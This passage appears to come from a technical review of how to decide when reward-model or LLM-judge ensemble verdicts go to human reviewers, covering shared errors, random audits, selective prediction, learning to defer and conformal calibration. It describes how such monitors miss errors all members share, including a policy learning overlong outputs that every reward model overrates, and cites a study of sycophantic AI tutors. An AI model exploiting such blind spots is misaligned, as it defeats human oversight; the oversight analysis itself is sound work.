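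Afrin and Shihab also derived a certificate, a guaranteed upper limit on the chosen response's error that an operator can calculate from a sample of response pairs with known quality. They tested it on school math problems using 80 pairs. The limit held in all 855 settings, but it was never lower than the largest error the scoring scale allowed, so it was always uninformative. A useful limit would have required about 100,000 pairs.

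Larger models from more developers share errors too. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* tested nine judges from seven model families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and found that together they were worth about 2.2 independent judges. They decided whether one sentence follows from another, and the majority view of 100 human annotators counted as the right answer. At the measured average correlation of 0.39, adding more similar judges could never make the panel worth more than about 2.6 independent ones. On pairs of responses from RewardBench, the task closest to a reward model's, the nine judges were worth only 2.0. Human panels were worth between 4.0 and 5.8, although that estimate treats all annotators as interchangeable.

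The judges agreed unanimously on 319 of 1,000 items and were wrong on 29 of those, or 9.1%. If their errors had been independent, they would have been wrong on about 0.02%. Disagreement was still informative, since the majority was wrong on 36.9% of the other 681 items. Sending all 681 to people would have caught about 90% of the panel's mistakes, but it would have meant reviewing 68% of the items and still missing the 29 unanimous mistakes.

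The judges disagreed on 22 of the 51 items that all nine got wrong, so they must have chosen different wrong answers. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) points out that disagreement reveals this kind of failure, but not one in which they all choose the same wrong answer. A comparison of two responses has only one wrong answer, so reward models that all choose wrongly will always agree.

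You can't calculate the rate of unanimous mistakes from the effective number of models. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves that the correlations between pairs of models don't determine how often all of them fail together. A small example shows why. Two three-model ensembles judge four equally common kinds of case, each with two possible answers.

| Kind of case | Models that are wrong in ensemble X | Models that are wrong in ensemble Y |
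|---|---|---|
| A | None | 1, 2 and 3 |
| B | 1 and 2 | 1 |
| C | 1 and 3 | 2 |
| D | 2 and 3 | 3 |

In both ensembles, each model is wrong half the time, and any two models' errors are uncorrelated. Yet when all the models in an ensemble agree, ensemble X is always right and ensemble Y is always wrong.

Chen also found a gap in practice, where 67 models all failed on 17 of 330 competition math problems (5.2%), while estimates based on their pairwise correlations predicted 2.1% to 2.3%. With only 17 such problems, the size of the gap is uncertain.

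### Checking cases on which the ensemble agrees

The missing evidence has to come from outside the ensemble, most directly from a random audit. People label a random sample of the cases that the ensemble would otherwise decide alone, and their labels give an estimate of q that doesn't depend on the models' scores.

Suppose people check 300 randomly chosen cases where the reward models agree and find no mistakes. If the true error rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^300, which falls to 5% when p is about 1%. The audit therefore shows with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%. For any error-free sample, this upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of cases checked.

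An error-free audit of 300 cases doesn't rule out a 1% error rate. In the earlier example of a service with 10,000 outputs a day and reviewers who can read 500, the ensemble decides the other 9,500 alone, so a 1% error rate would mean 95 mistakes a day. Lowering the upper limit on the error rate to 0.1% would take about 3,000 error-free cases.

Audits of cases where judges agreed have found failure rates far above 1%. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk*, tested whether AI tutors give up a correct explanation when a student pushes back. Two language models judged 4,529 tutor responses and disagreed on 530. The researchers read all 530 and classified 520 as failures, so disagreement was a strong sign of failure. They also read a random sample of responses on which the judges agreed. Both judges had passed all 98 usable responses in that sample, but the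 researchers found that 10 were failures.

The paper's overall failure rate of 14.1% includes those 10 failures but not any similar ones among the unread responses on which the judges agreed. The judges unanimously passed about 3,900 responses. If 10.2% of these were failures, there were about 400, nearly as many as the researchers found by reading every disputed case. The overall failure rate would then be about 23%. This estimate is rough because it is based on only 98 audited cases, and the rate could plausibly be anywhere from 18% to 29%.

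An audit can also show what kind of mistake the models share. In Gun's sample, the full readings confirmed 138 of 140 unanimous "yes" answers, so nearly all the unanimous mistakes were missed limits. Among reports where the models had received some text and all answered "no", the readings found a limit in 11 of 60 that had a loan agreement attached and in 5 of 120 that didn't. An operator with these results would know to check more of the unanimous "no" answers on reports with loan agreements. For reward models, useful groups to compare might be responses that are unusually long, contain lists, or score far above the policy's earlier outputs.

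### Splitting the review budget

Reviews of disputed cases and random audits compete for the same reviewers. Suppose the service uses its 500 daily reviews to check the 300 most disputed cases and 200 drawn at random from the other 9,700. The reviewers find these mistakes:

| Group | Cases in the group | Cases reviewed | Mistakes found | Estimated mistakes in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most disputed | 300 | 300 | 90 | 90 |
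| All others | 9,700 | 200 | 4 | 194 |
| Total | 10,000 | 500 | 94 | 284 |

To estimate the overall error rate, the operator weights each mistake by the number of cases it represents, because reviewers read every disputed case but only about 2% of the others. A disputed case represents only itself, while an audited case represents 9,700/200, or 48.5, cases. The weighted total is 90 + 4 × 48.5 = 284 mistakes, an error rate of 2.8% before any corrections. Dividing the 94 mistakes found by the 500 reviews would give 18.8%, which is far too high.

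All of the statistical uncertainty comes from the random cases. Four mistakes in 200 are compatible with an error rate between about 0.5% and 5%, so the total number of mistakes could be anywhere from about 140 to 580. Most of them are probably in the undisputed cases, even though the error rate is 15 times as high in the disputed ones. After the reviewers correct the 94 mistakes they found, about 190 remain in the 9,500 cases that nobody read.

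The audit also takes reviewers away from disputed cases, where they might correct more mistakes. If the next 200 most disputed cases had an error rate of 15%, reviewing them would have corrected 30 mistakes instead of 4. In that case, the operator gives up 26 corrections a day to learn about the 190 mistakes that remain. This makes most sense if the operator will use the results to make a change, such as adding new training labels or a rule about response length. If the ensemble and the policy stay the same, the operator can run a smaller audit each day and combine the results over several weeks. After either is retrained, the operator has to restart the count, because the old results describe outputs that the service no longer produces.

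The best split depends on the goal. To estimate the overall error rate most precisely, Jerzy Neyman's 1934 rule assigns reviews in proportion to each group's size times the standard deviation of its results. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026) applies the same rule to label audits, taking a group's size as the number of cases still unchecked. For a group with error rate p, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)). In the example, the products are 300 × 0.46 = 138 for the disputed cases and 9,700 × 0.14 = 1,358 for the others, so only about 46 of the 500 reviews would go to disputed cases. An operator who wanted to correct as many mistakes as possible would instead review all 300 disputed cases and use the remaining 200 reviews on the others.

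Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, show how much precision an audit can lose when labels are divided poorly among groups of answers. They simulated 5,000 audits of one model's answers to a multiple-choice test, with 200 labels in each audit. The answers were grouped by the model's stated confidence, and the groups differed greatly in size. When every group received the same number of labels, the estimate of accuracy was typically off by 4.56 percentage points. Dividing labels in proportion to group size cut this error to 2.46 points, and the best possible split cut it to 2.41. The weighted estimate stayed accurate on average even though the model's stated confidence was unreliable, because the method uses confidence only to form the groups. Ensemble disagreement can also be used to form groups, even when it is a poor measure of error.

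### When the auditors are wrong

A random audit can miss the ensemble's errors if its reviewers share the haste or tastes of the people who labeled the training data, because they may approve the same bad responses that the ensemble scores highly. Reviewers need an advantage over the original labelers, such as more time, access to sources or expertise in the subject. Hiding the ensemble's scores and mixing the random cases with the disputed ones also helps keep reviewers from approving a case just because the models agreed on it.

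Reviewers can also make an ensemble look worse than it is. When real mistakes are rare, even a low rate of wrong objections can produce more false errors than real ones. If reviewers wrongly reject 2% of good verdicts, an audit of a perfect ensemble will report a 2% error rate. Gun had this problem in a related test, in which twelve models answered a broader question about 500 documents and a stronger language model acted as the reviewer. The reviewer objected to 11 of the answers on which all twelve models agreed. Gun checked these objections and found that two identified real mistakes by the models, seven were the reviewer's errors, and two were unclear. An audit usually produces only a few objections, so getting a second opinion on each one takes little work.

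Replacing the human auditors with another language model often doesn't reduce human labeling, because people still have to measure that model's error rates. Choi and colleagues compared 56 pairings of a model under test and a model acting as judge. Even under idealized conditions, only 6 needed fewer human labels than a direct audit, and none did on questions with images. Many judges were fairly accurate overall but accepted too many wrong answers.

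Random audits are weakest against rare, severe mistakes. An error that affects one output in 10,000 has only a 3% chance of appearing in a sample of 300, and an operator would need about 30,000 error-free cases to show that the error rate is no higher than one in 10,000. If one such output could do serious harm, the operator has to search for such errors deliberately, for example by having people write prompts designed to make every model in the ensemble fail.

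## How does the trigger compare with selective prediction and learning to defer?

Selective prediction is the study of systems that can abstain. Such a system has a predictor, which produces a verdict on every case, and a confidence score, which determines whether the system uses that verdict. A disagreement trigger fits this description because the ensemble produces a verdict and lower disagreement is treated as higher confidence. The field is decades older than reward models and has a standard way to test confidence scores.

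### Chow's rule and the error–coverage curve

C. K. Chow first studied when machines that read printed characters should abstain, then gave the general theory in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). Suppose a wrong decision has a loss of 1 and abstaining has a loss of t. If the most likely answer has probability p, choosing it has an expected loss of 1 − p, so the system should abstain when 1 − p is greater than t. With t = 0.1, it decides only when p is at least 0.9.

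Operators often can't assign a penalty to abstaining. They may instead set a maximum error rate for accepted cases and automate as many as possible, or fix the coverage and minimize errors. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, prove that all three approaches lead to the same strategy, which is to accept the cases least likely to be wrong, up to some threshold. The penalty, error target or review budget only determines the threshold, so the score needs to rank cases correctly by their chance of error.

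Suppose an ensemble judges 10,000 cases in five groups of 2,000, with error rates of 1%, 3%, 8%, 20% and 40%. The table shows the error rate among accepted cases for a score that ranks the groups correctly and for one that swaps the 8% and 20% groups.

| Coverage | Correct order | Two groups swapped |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1% | 1% |
| 40% | 2% | 2% |
| 60% | 4% | 8% |
| 80% | 8% | 8% |
| 100% | 14.4% | 14.4% |

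Plotting either column against coverage gives an error–coverage curve. The two scores are equally good for an operator who can review 20% of cases, but the swap doubles the accepted error rate for one who can review 40%. A comparison at a single coverage level can therefore be misleading.

In *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010) studied which trade-offs between error and coverage are achievable, and one of their results supports using disagreement as the signal to abstain. Their method considers every rule that fits the training data perfectly and abstains whenever any two of them conflict. If the labels contain no mistakes and the true rule is among the candidates, the accepted verdicts are never wrong, and no other method with zero error can accept more cases. With a finite number of candidate rules, the share of rejected cases shrinks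 roughly in proportion to one over the number of labels. With infinitely many, there may be no useful coverage, and El-Yaniv and Wiener construct a case in which even linear classifiers have to reject everything.

A reward-model ensemble is a poor substitute for the full set of rules that fit the data, even apart from its noisy labels. If 10% of those rules would reverse the verdict on a case, five members drawn at random from the full set would still all agree 59% of the time, and members fine-tuned from one language model are more alike than random draws.

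### A fair test for disagreement

In practice, a simpler score than ensemble disagreement may do better. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) compared two scores for image classifiers. The first was the probability that the network gave to its top answer, and the second was how much that probability varied over repeated runs with random parts of the network switched off. The second score is a stand-in for ensemble disagreement that takes less compute.

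On two smaller datasets, the scores were almost equally good. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, when each score was used to accept 60% of the answers, 10% of those accepted using the top-answer probability were wrong, compared with more than 20% using the variation score. These were image classifiers from 2017, so the size of the difference may not carry over to reward models, but an operator can't assume that the more elaborate score is better.

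A fair test keeps the verdicts fixed and compares the curves of several scores on the same human-labeled cases. For a reward-model ensemble, the obvious candidates are disagreement, the entropy of the average prediction and the size of the average margin. A single reward model with its own margin as the score is also worth testing, but this changes the verdicts as well as the score. If the ensemble's average is more accurate, its curve will start lower at full coverage, and readers may credit disagreement with an improvement that came from averaging.

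Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, compare each curve with that of a perfect score, which would rank every wrong verdict last. For the ensemble in the earlier example, a perfect score would produce no errors until coverage passed 85.6%. On CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 categories, ensembles of five networks came closer to the perfect curve than the other methods tested. Rabanser and Papernot attribute this to how averaging reorders the predictions, so the result supports using an ensemble, but not specifically using its disagreement as the score.

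### When a review pays for itself

Chow's rule puts one fixed price on abstaining. When a person takes over, the price has two parts, because the review costs money and the reviewer may also be wrong. Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal (2026), in *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention*, include both. Let L be the cost of a wrong decision, c the cost of a review, h the reviewers' error rate and q the chance that the automatic verdict is wrong. Then

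expected cost of the automatic verdict = qL

expected cost of a review = c + hL

Review pays when qL > c + hL, or

q > c/L + h

If a wrong decision costs 100, a review costs 4 and reviewers err 5% of the time, the average total cost of sending a case to review is 4 + 5 = 9. Review is therefore worthwhile when the chance of error without it exceeds 9%. The threshold would be 4% with perfect reviewers and 19% with reviewers who err 15% of the time.

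In the five-group example, the operator should review the groups with error rates of 20% and 40%. The 6,000 automatic verdicts then include 240 mistakes, which cost 24,000, and the 4,000 reviews cost 36,000, for a total of 60,000. Full automation would cost 144,000, and reviewing everything would cost 90,000.

Singh and colleagues also calculate a break-even price for a whole review system by dividing the saving in error costs by the number of reviews. In this example, the saving is 100,000 after subtracting the cost of reviewers' mistakes, or 25 per review. But a review in the 20% group saves only 15, so an operator who paid up to 25 for every review could overspend. The operator should therefore apply the break-even test to each group separately. At a price of 20, for example, reviewing both groups costs 124,000 in total, which is still less than full automation, but reviewing only the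 40% group lowers the total to 114,000.

The threshold also depends on the verdict when some mistakes are worse than others. Suppose an ensemble decides whether to release or block a response, with a loss of 100 for releasing a bad one and 10 for blocking a good one. With the same reviewers, checking a "release" verdict is worthwhile when its chance of error exceeds about 5%, but checking a "block" verdict is worthwhile only above about 62%. A trigger with one disagreement threshold for both verdicts would waste reviews on blocked responses and miss some of the dangerous releases.

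### From a disagreement score to a chance of error

The break-even rule needs the probability that the verdict is wrong, but a Jensen–Shannon disagreement of 0.285 doesn't mean a 28.5% chance of error. The operator has to estimate that probability from a calibration set of human-labeled cases, which must include cases where the ensemble agrees. A simple method is to sort these cases by disagreement, divide them into groups and measure the error rate in each. The operator then sets the review threshold at the level of disagreement where the error rate crosses 9%.

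This takes many labels. If 18 of the 200 verdicts in a group are wrong, the observed error rate is 9%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 14%. Geifman and El-Yaniv account for this uncertainty by choosing a threshold that keeps the true error rate below a target with a stated probability. Conformal methods also offer this kind of guarantee.

Converting disagreement to a probability doesn't make it better at selecting cases for review. If the estimated chance of error always rises with disagreement, the cases stay in the same order, and people with a fixed review budget see the same ones. Rabanser and Papernot make this point about calibration in general. It also applies to a single reward model, because dividing all its margins by a constant makes its probabilities less extreme but doesn't change the order of the margins. Changing the order takes additional information.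 The operator could train a small model to predict mistakes from disagreement, the average margin and the length of the response together.

Different kinds of cases may also need different thresholds. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities are wrong, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. Similarly, a reward-model ensemble could use separate maps for short and long responses if random audits find more shared errors on the long ones.

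A calibration set can show that even unanimous cases need review. In the study of AI tutors described earlier, about 10% of the audited responses that both judges had passed were failures. At the costs used here, reviewing every unanimously passed response would have been worthwhile.

### Sending a case to whoever will do better

The analysis so far assumes that the reviewers' error rate h is the same on every case, but learning to defer allows it to vary. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) introduced the method for systems in which a model can pass a case to an outside decision-maker, such as a doctor or a judge. Ordinary training with a reject option applies the same penalty each time the model passes. Madras and colleagues instead set the penalty to the loss the decision-maker would incur on that case, and prove that the two training objectives are equivalent if this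 loss is the same for every case.

They give the example of a model that is often wrong about melanomas without pigment, an unusual form of skin cancer. A rule based only on the model's uncertainty would pass these cases to a doctor. But if the doctor is even less accurate on them, the model should decide.

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, prove that the fewest mistakes come from deferring whenever the expert is at least as likely to be right as the model. With a price for each review, the break-even rule becomes

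q(x) > c/L + h(x)

where both error rates now depend on the case x.

Suppose an ensemble judges 100 long mathematical proofs and 100 answers about a company's refund policy, and reviewers have time for 100 of the 200 cases. They have a few minutes for each, which is enough to look up a policy but not to check a proof.

| Type of case | Ensemble's error rate | Reviewers' error rate | Review pays above |
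|---|---|---|---|
| Proofs | 40% | 45% | 49% |
| Refund answers | 20% | 2% | 6% |

Without any review, the system makes 60 mistakes. Selective prediction sends the proofs to reviewers because the ensemble is least reliable on them, and the total rises to 65. Learning to defer sends the refund answers instead, and the total falls to 42. Even a perfect estimate of the ensemble's chance of error would not have improved selective prediction's choice, because the method doesn't consider how accurate the reviewers are.

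To estimate h(x), the operator needs past cases with both a reviewer's verdict and a reliable answer. For refund questions, the written policy can supply the answer. For preferences, a reviewer's opinion may predict what users want no better than the opinions in the training data do, so the operator might need to compare individual reviewers with a larger panel. Reviewers may also be less accurate, or biased, on cases about a particular group of people. Madras and colleagues point out that a model less biased than the reviewers should then defer less often on those cases.

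The simplest way to use these data is to estimate the model's accuracy and the expert's accuracy separately, then compare them on each case. Mozannar and Sontag give an example where this fails. The expert is perfect on the larger of two groups of cases, and the model is too simple to fit both groups. Trained alone, the model does badly on both, but if it is trained together with the deferral rule, it can fit the smaller group well because the larger group goes to the expert. Their method adds a "defer" option to the model's possible answers and, during training, rewards that option on cases where the expert was right.

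*Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) notes that this joint training objective, and several that followed it, can miss a perfect division of labor even when the model could learn one. An operator with a finished reward-model ensemble probably loses little by starting with the separate comparison, which doesn't require retraining the reward models. Mozannar and Sontag expect joint training to help most when data or model capacity is limited.

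Timing also matters for AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* that the system should decide when to intervene by estimating whether intervening now would change the outcome, not by estimating the chance of failure. If an agent has already sent a confidential file to the wrong person, its chance of failure is 100%, but reviewing its next step won't get the file back. An earlier step with a 10% chance of failure may have been the better one to check.

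### Requiring every judge to agree

The strictest disagreement trigger accepts a verdict only if it is unanimous. *CUARewardBench* (Youtu-Agent Team, 2025) tested this rule on agents that operate desktop software. Human annotators labeled 272 complete runs as successes or failures and 346 steps as good or bad. The judges were general vision-language models with written instructions, not reward models trained on preferences. The main ensemble combined GLM-4.5V, run with two prompts, and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, run with one of those prompts.

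When all three judges called a run a success, they were right 89.8% of the time, compared with 93.3% when all three called it a failure. When they all rated a step "good", they were right 81.7% of the time, compared with 85.1% when they all rated it "bad".

These figures don't include coverage, but it can be calculated from the other reported rates. The judges agreed on about 178 of the 272 runs (65%) and were wrong on about 15 of those. A majority vote on every run made 46 mistakes, so the other 31 must have been in the 94 disputed runs. Having people review those runs, 35% of the total, would have caught about two thirds of the majority vote's mistakes. On steps, the judges agreed only 45% of the time, and about 17% of the verdicts they agreed on were wrong.

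Unanimity was worth more when the judges differed more.

| Judges that had to agree on a run | Coverage | Accepted error rate |
|---|---|---|
| GLM, run twice with one prompt | 85% | 17% |
| GLM and Qwen with the same prompt | 75% | 13% |
| GLM with two prompts, and Qwen with one | 65% | 8% |

With that prompt, a single GLM judge was wrong on 20% of all runs, so running it twice and dropping the conflicts barely helped. Error rates fall in the lower rows, but so does coverage, and some of the improvement may come from abstaining more. *CUARewardBench* did not test whether another score, such as one judge's stated confidence, would have done as well at 65% coverage. It also can't show a full curve of error against coverage, because three yes-or-no votes are either unanimous or split two to one. An operator with time to review only 10% of cases would need another score to choose among the disputed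 ones.

The error rates also depend on the benchmark's mix of cases. About half of its runs are successes, and its designers left out tasks that nearly every agent or no agent could do. If the judges behaved the same way on an agent that succeeded only once in ten tries, they would unanimously approve about 57% of its successes and 7% of its failures. Because failures would outnumber successes nine to one, only about 48% of the unanimously approved runs would be successes, compared with 89.8% on the benchmark.

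### When abstaining makes the results worse

Operators usually expect that demanding more confidence will make the accepted decisions more accurate. Doku (2026), in *The Confidence Gate Theorem*, gives the exact condition under which this holds for systems that rank items or cases, such as recommenders and hospital triage queues. Suppose the operator raises the confidence threshold from t₁ to t₂. The cases accepted at t₁ consist of those above t₂ and those in the band between the two thresholds, so

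accuracy above t₁ = w × accuracy above t₂ + (1 − w) × accuracy in the band

where w is the share of the cases above t₁ that are also above t₂. Removing the band raises accuracy only if the band is less accurate than the cases above it. Accuracy therefore never falls as the threshold rises if, and only if, no band is more accurate than everything above it. Doku calls a band that breaks this condition an inversion zone.

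Shared errors can create an inversion zone in a reward-model ensemble. Suppose its verdicts on 1,000 cases are right at these rates:

| Agreement | Cases | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 400 | 88% |
| Moderate | 400 | 94% |
| Weak | 200 | 70% |

Accuracy is 86.8% overall and rises to 91% if people review the cases with weak agreement. If they also review the cases with moderate agreement, the accuracy of the remaining automatic decisions falls to 88%. This could happen if a policy had learned to write overlong summaries that every ensemble member overrates, since many of those summaries would end up in the group with strong agreement.

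Doku tested the condition on several datasets. In one, the model had to assign a care pathway to each of 10,000 hospital stays. It was right 35% of the time overall and 93% of the time on the 3% of cases where it was most confident, and accuracy never fell as the confidence threshold rose. Confidence therefore ranked the cases well, but automating only that top 3% would leave the other 97% to people.

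The results were less favorable under distribution shift. Doku trained a model on early movie ratings, tested it on later ones and used the number of past ratings as the confidence score. The typical error was 1.027 stars on all predictions. It fell to 1.021 when the system dropped the 10% of predictions with the least data behind them, but rose to 1.035 when it dropped 25%, which was worse than not abstaining. When the shift came from new users with no earlier ratings, the error fell steadily from 1.057 to 1.012 as the system dropped up to 25% of predictions. According to Doku, counting past ratings identifies cases with too little data, but not cases where people's tastes have changed.

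Ensemble disagreement was the best of the scores tested on the later ratings. With five models that differed only in their random seeds, dropping the 25% of predictions with the most disagreement reduced the error from 1.024 to 1.001, although the error rose slightly at one point as more predictions were dropped. The score based on counts put the cases in the wrong order, so resetting its thresholds on recent data did not help. Over four successive blocks of ratings, its average error at 15% abstention was 1.032 with updated thresholds and 1.028 with the original ones.

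This is some of the better evidence for disagreement under distribution shift, but it comes mainly from one movie dataset. Viewers' tastes also changed for reasons unrelated to the model's errors, whereas a policy in training moves toward responses that the reward models overrate. An operator can look for inversion zones by grouping randomly audited cases by disagreement and comparing their error rates. If the reward models are wrong more often when they agree strongly than when they agree moderately, tightening the threshold will make the automatic decisions worse. The operator needs to repeat this check whenever the policy changes.

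## What does conformal calibration add, and when does its guarantee fail?

With conformal calibration, an operator chooses the highest acceptable error rate, α, and uses a calibration set to find a disagreement threshold that should keep errors within it. The number of reviews then depends on how good the ensemble and its disagreement score are. An operator who instead sets the threshold from the review budget knows how many cases people will check, but not how many of the remaining verdicts will be wrong.

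Conformal methods set only the threshold for human review. They need a separate score to rank the cases, such as ensemble disagreement, entropy, or a single reward model's margin. Calibration doesn't change that ranking, so mistakes that the score ranks among the safest cases stay there.

### Exchangeability

The guarantee assumes that the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Drawing them all at random from the same source is enough. A rough check is whether the new case's date, its length or the version of the policy that wrote it would help someone pick it out from among the calibration cases. If so, the assumption is in doubt.

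*Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues, 2024) describes an early method for language models that relies on this assumption. Google's Gemini Pro wrote several answers to each question and then judged which of them matched. The system returned the answer with the most matches, or "I don't know" if too few answers matched.

Their basic rule counts accepted errors as a share of all questions, including those on which the system abstained. With n calibration cases, a threshold passes if

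(accepted errors + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

With 400 cases and α = 10%, calibration allows up to 39 accepted errors, however many cases the system accepts. A system that accepts only 60 cases and gets 39 of them wrong therefore meets the limit, although 65% of its accepted verdicts are wrong. An operator who wants to rely on the system's automatic verdicts needs a limit on the error rate among accepted cases instead.

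### The rule in SCOPE

Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *SCOPE*, give a rule for that limit, which builds on an earlier method called *LEC* (2025). Each calibration case gets a number. It is 1 − α if the system accepts a wrong verdict, −α if it accepts a right one, and 0 if it abstains. The sum over all cases is

accepted errors − α × accepted cases

and it is zero or less exactly when the accepted error rate is at most α. The rule in *SCOPE* asks for slightly more:

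accepted errors − α × accepted cases ≤ −1

The extra 1 allows for the new case, which adds at most 1 − α, so the sum over all n + 1 cases is at most −α, still below zero. Badshah and colleagues then argue that, under exchangeability, the new case could have been any of the n + 1, so its expected number is also below zero and the accepted error rate is at most α. This last step has a gap, which matters most when the score is poor.

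With α = 10% and 200 accepted cases, the rule requires errors − 20 ≤ −1, so at most 19 verdicts may be wrong. A threshold must accept at least 10 cases to pass, and if it accepts exactly 10, all of them must be right. If several thresholds pass, the method uses the one that accepts the most cases.

### A stricter limit

The guarantee in *SCOPE* is an average over the calibration sets an operator might have drawn, so an unlucky set can produce a threshold whose true error rate is well above α. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) instead limits the chance of this to a level δ that the operator chooses.

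Their method tests each threshold by asking how often so few errors would occur if the true error rate were α. With k errors among m accepted cases, the threshold passes if

P(Binomial(m, α) ≤ k) ≤ δ

Suppose 200 cases are accepted, with α = 10% and δ = 10%. If the true error rate were 10%, 14 or fewer errors would occur about 9% of the time and 15 or fewer about 14% of the time. The limit is therefore 14 errors, compared with 19 under the rule in *SCOPE*. With δ = 5%, the limit falls to 12. The method starts at the strictest threshold and loosens it step by step until a test fails. With δ = 10%, the first threshold must accept at least 22 cases to pass, even if none of them are errors.

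Suppose an operator has 400 labeled cases, sorted by ensemble disagreement, and considers four thresholds with α = 10% and δ = 10%.

| Least disputed cases accepted | Wrong verdicts | Errors − 10% of accepted cases | Most errors allowed, *SCOPE* | Most errors allowed, *Trust or Escalate* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | −6 | 9 | 5 |
| 200 | 12 | −8 | 19 | 14 |
| 300 | 27 | −3 | 29 | 22 |
| 400 | 50 | +10 | 39 | 31 |

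The rule in *SCOPE* accepts the 300 least disputed cases, of which 9% are wrong. The stricter test accepts 200, of which 6% are wrong. For a service with 10,000 outputs a day, using the stricter test to protect against an unlucky calibration set raises the number of daily reviews from about 2,500 to about 5,000. A larger calibration set reduces the difference, because the stricter test's error limit moves closer to 10% as the number of accepted cases grows.

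### Coverage and errors in the two studies

Badshah and colleagues tested their rule on language-model judges that choose the better of two responses. They showed each judge every pair in both orders, averaged the two preference probabilities and used the entropy of that average as the score. A reward-model ensemble's entropy score is computed the same way, but from different models' probabilities instead of one judge's probabilities for the two orders. Each of the three main datasets had 2,000 human-labeled comparisons without ties, half for calibration and half for testing. The table shows coverage at α = 10%, averaged over 1,000 random splits.

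| Judge | MT-Bench | RewardBench | Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 24.6% | 59.4% | 43.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 50.4% | 89.2% | 46.6% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 50.2% | 98.3% | 55.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 54.3% | 93.5% | 58.3% |

The error rate on accepted comparisons averaged between 9.7% and 9.9% in every condition tested, compared with 12% to 27% without abstention. The limit held, but on MT-Bench, a set of multi-turn questions, the judges left about half or more of the comparisons for someone else to decide. At α = 5%, the smallest judge decided only 1.8% of them.

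The study also included a simpler rule, which used the judge's probability from a single order as its score and left out the extra 1. It accepted as many cases as possible while keeping the calibration error at or below 10%. With the smallest judge on MT-Bench, this rule had an error rate of 11.6% and covered only 10.2% of cases. Dropping the extra 1 can only let more cases in, so the full method's higher coverage must come from its score. An operator with a poor score will probably gain more from improving it than from changing the conformal method.

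Jung and colleagues instead measured confidence as the average probability that five simulated annotators gave to the preferred response. Each annotator was the same language model prompted with a different handful of labeled examples. The score falls when the annotators disagree, but also when each of them is unsure, so it again works more like entropy than like a measure of disagreement alone.

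With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge on a set of chatbot responses, this score had an AUROC of 0.723 for separating right verdicts from wrong ones, compared with 0.642 for the model's own probability. With random labels in the examples, the AUROC was still 0.705, so most of the gain on that dataset came from varying the prompt and averaging. On Reddit summaries, the gain was smaller, and almost all of it depended on real labels.

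The full system passes unclear cases from cheaper models to stronger ones before it abstains. Jung and colleagues calibrated it on 500 cases with δ = 10% and repeated the test on 1,000 random splits. The comparison method uses GPT-4 Turbo alone and checks only that the error rate on the calibration set is below α.

| Data | α | Method | Coverage | Splits that met the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
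| Reddit summaries | 10% | *Trust or Escalate* | 55.7% | 90.8% |
| Reddit summaries | 10% | Calibration error only | 57.7% | 47.5% |
| Chatbot Arena | 15% | *Trust or Escalate* | 63.2% | 91.0% |
| Chatbot Arena | 15% | Calibration error only | 60.9% | 54.4% |

An operator gets one calibration set, so these success rates matter more than the average error. If a threshold's error rate on the calibration set is right at the target, its true error rate will exceed the target about half the time. The rule in *SCOPE* requires only one fewer calibration error, so with a large calibration set it will probably exceed the target nearly as often, with true error rates slightly above or below it. That may be acceptable for a low-stakes service, but the binomial test is better when exceeding the target has serious consequences.

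Jung and colleagues also compared the cases that the system judged with those on which it abstained. They collected three to five human labels for each case and measured the share that agreed with the majority, which averaged 90% on the judged cases and 82% on the others. People therefore also found the abstained cases harder, and a single reviewer may contradict the majority on nearly a fifth of them.

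### Labels count the errors that models share

Human calibration labels reveal errors that the ensemble members share and disagreement misses, because a wrong verdict counts against the threshold even if every member agreed on it. This is the strongest reason to calibrate a disagreement trigger on human labels instead of choosing a threshold that looks strict.

Suppose the ensemble is wrong on 12% of unanimous cases and on more of the disputed ones. No disagreement threshold can be expected to meet a 10% limit, because even the safest group exceeds it. If 500 calibration cases are unanimous and share one disagreement score, about 60 will be wrong. The rule in *SCOPE* allows 49 errors, and the binomial test allows about 40. By luck, the *SCOPE* rule would still accept the group in about 7% of calibration sets, and the binomial test would in fewer than 1%. In the remaining sets, every case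 goes to human review. This is expensive but correct, and the operator learns that the ensemble needs new training data or a better score.

Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, shows how much abstention a target requires at the very least. Let μ be the error rate without abstention and a the share of cases that the system sends to people. At best, all of those cases would have been wrong, so

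μ ≤ α(1 − a) + a, which gives a ≥ (μ − α) / (1 − α)

With μ = 20% and α = 10%, people must review at least 11% of cases. A score can reach this minimum only if every case it sends to review is a mistake. If the score is unrelated to the errors and μ is above α, the only valid choice is to abstain on every case.

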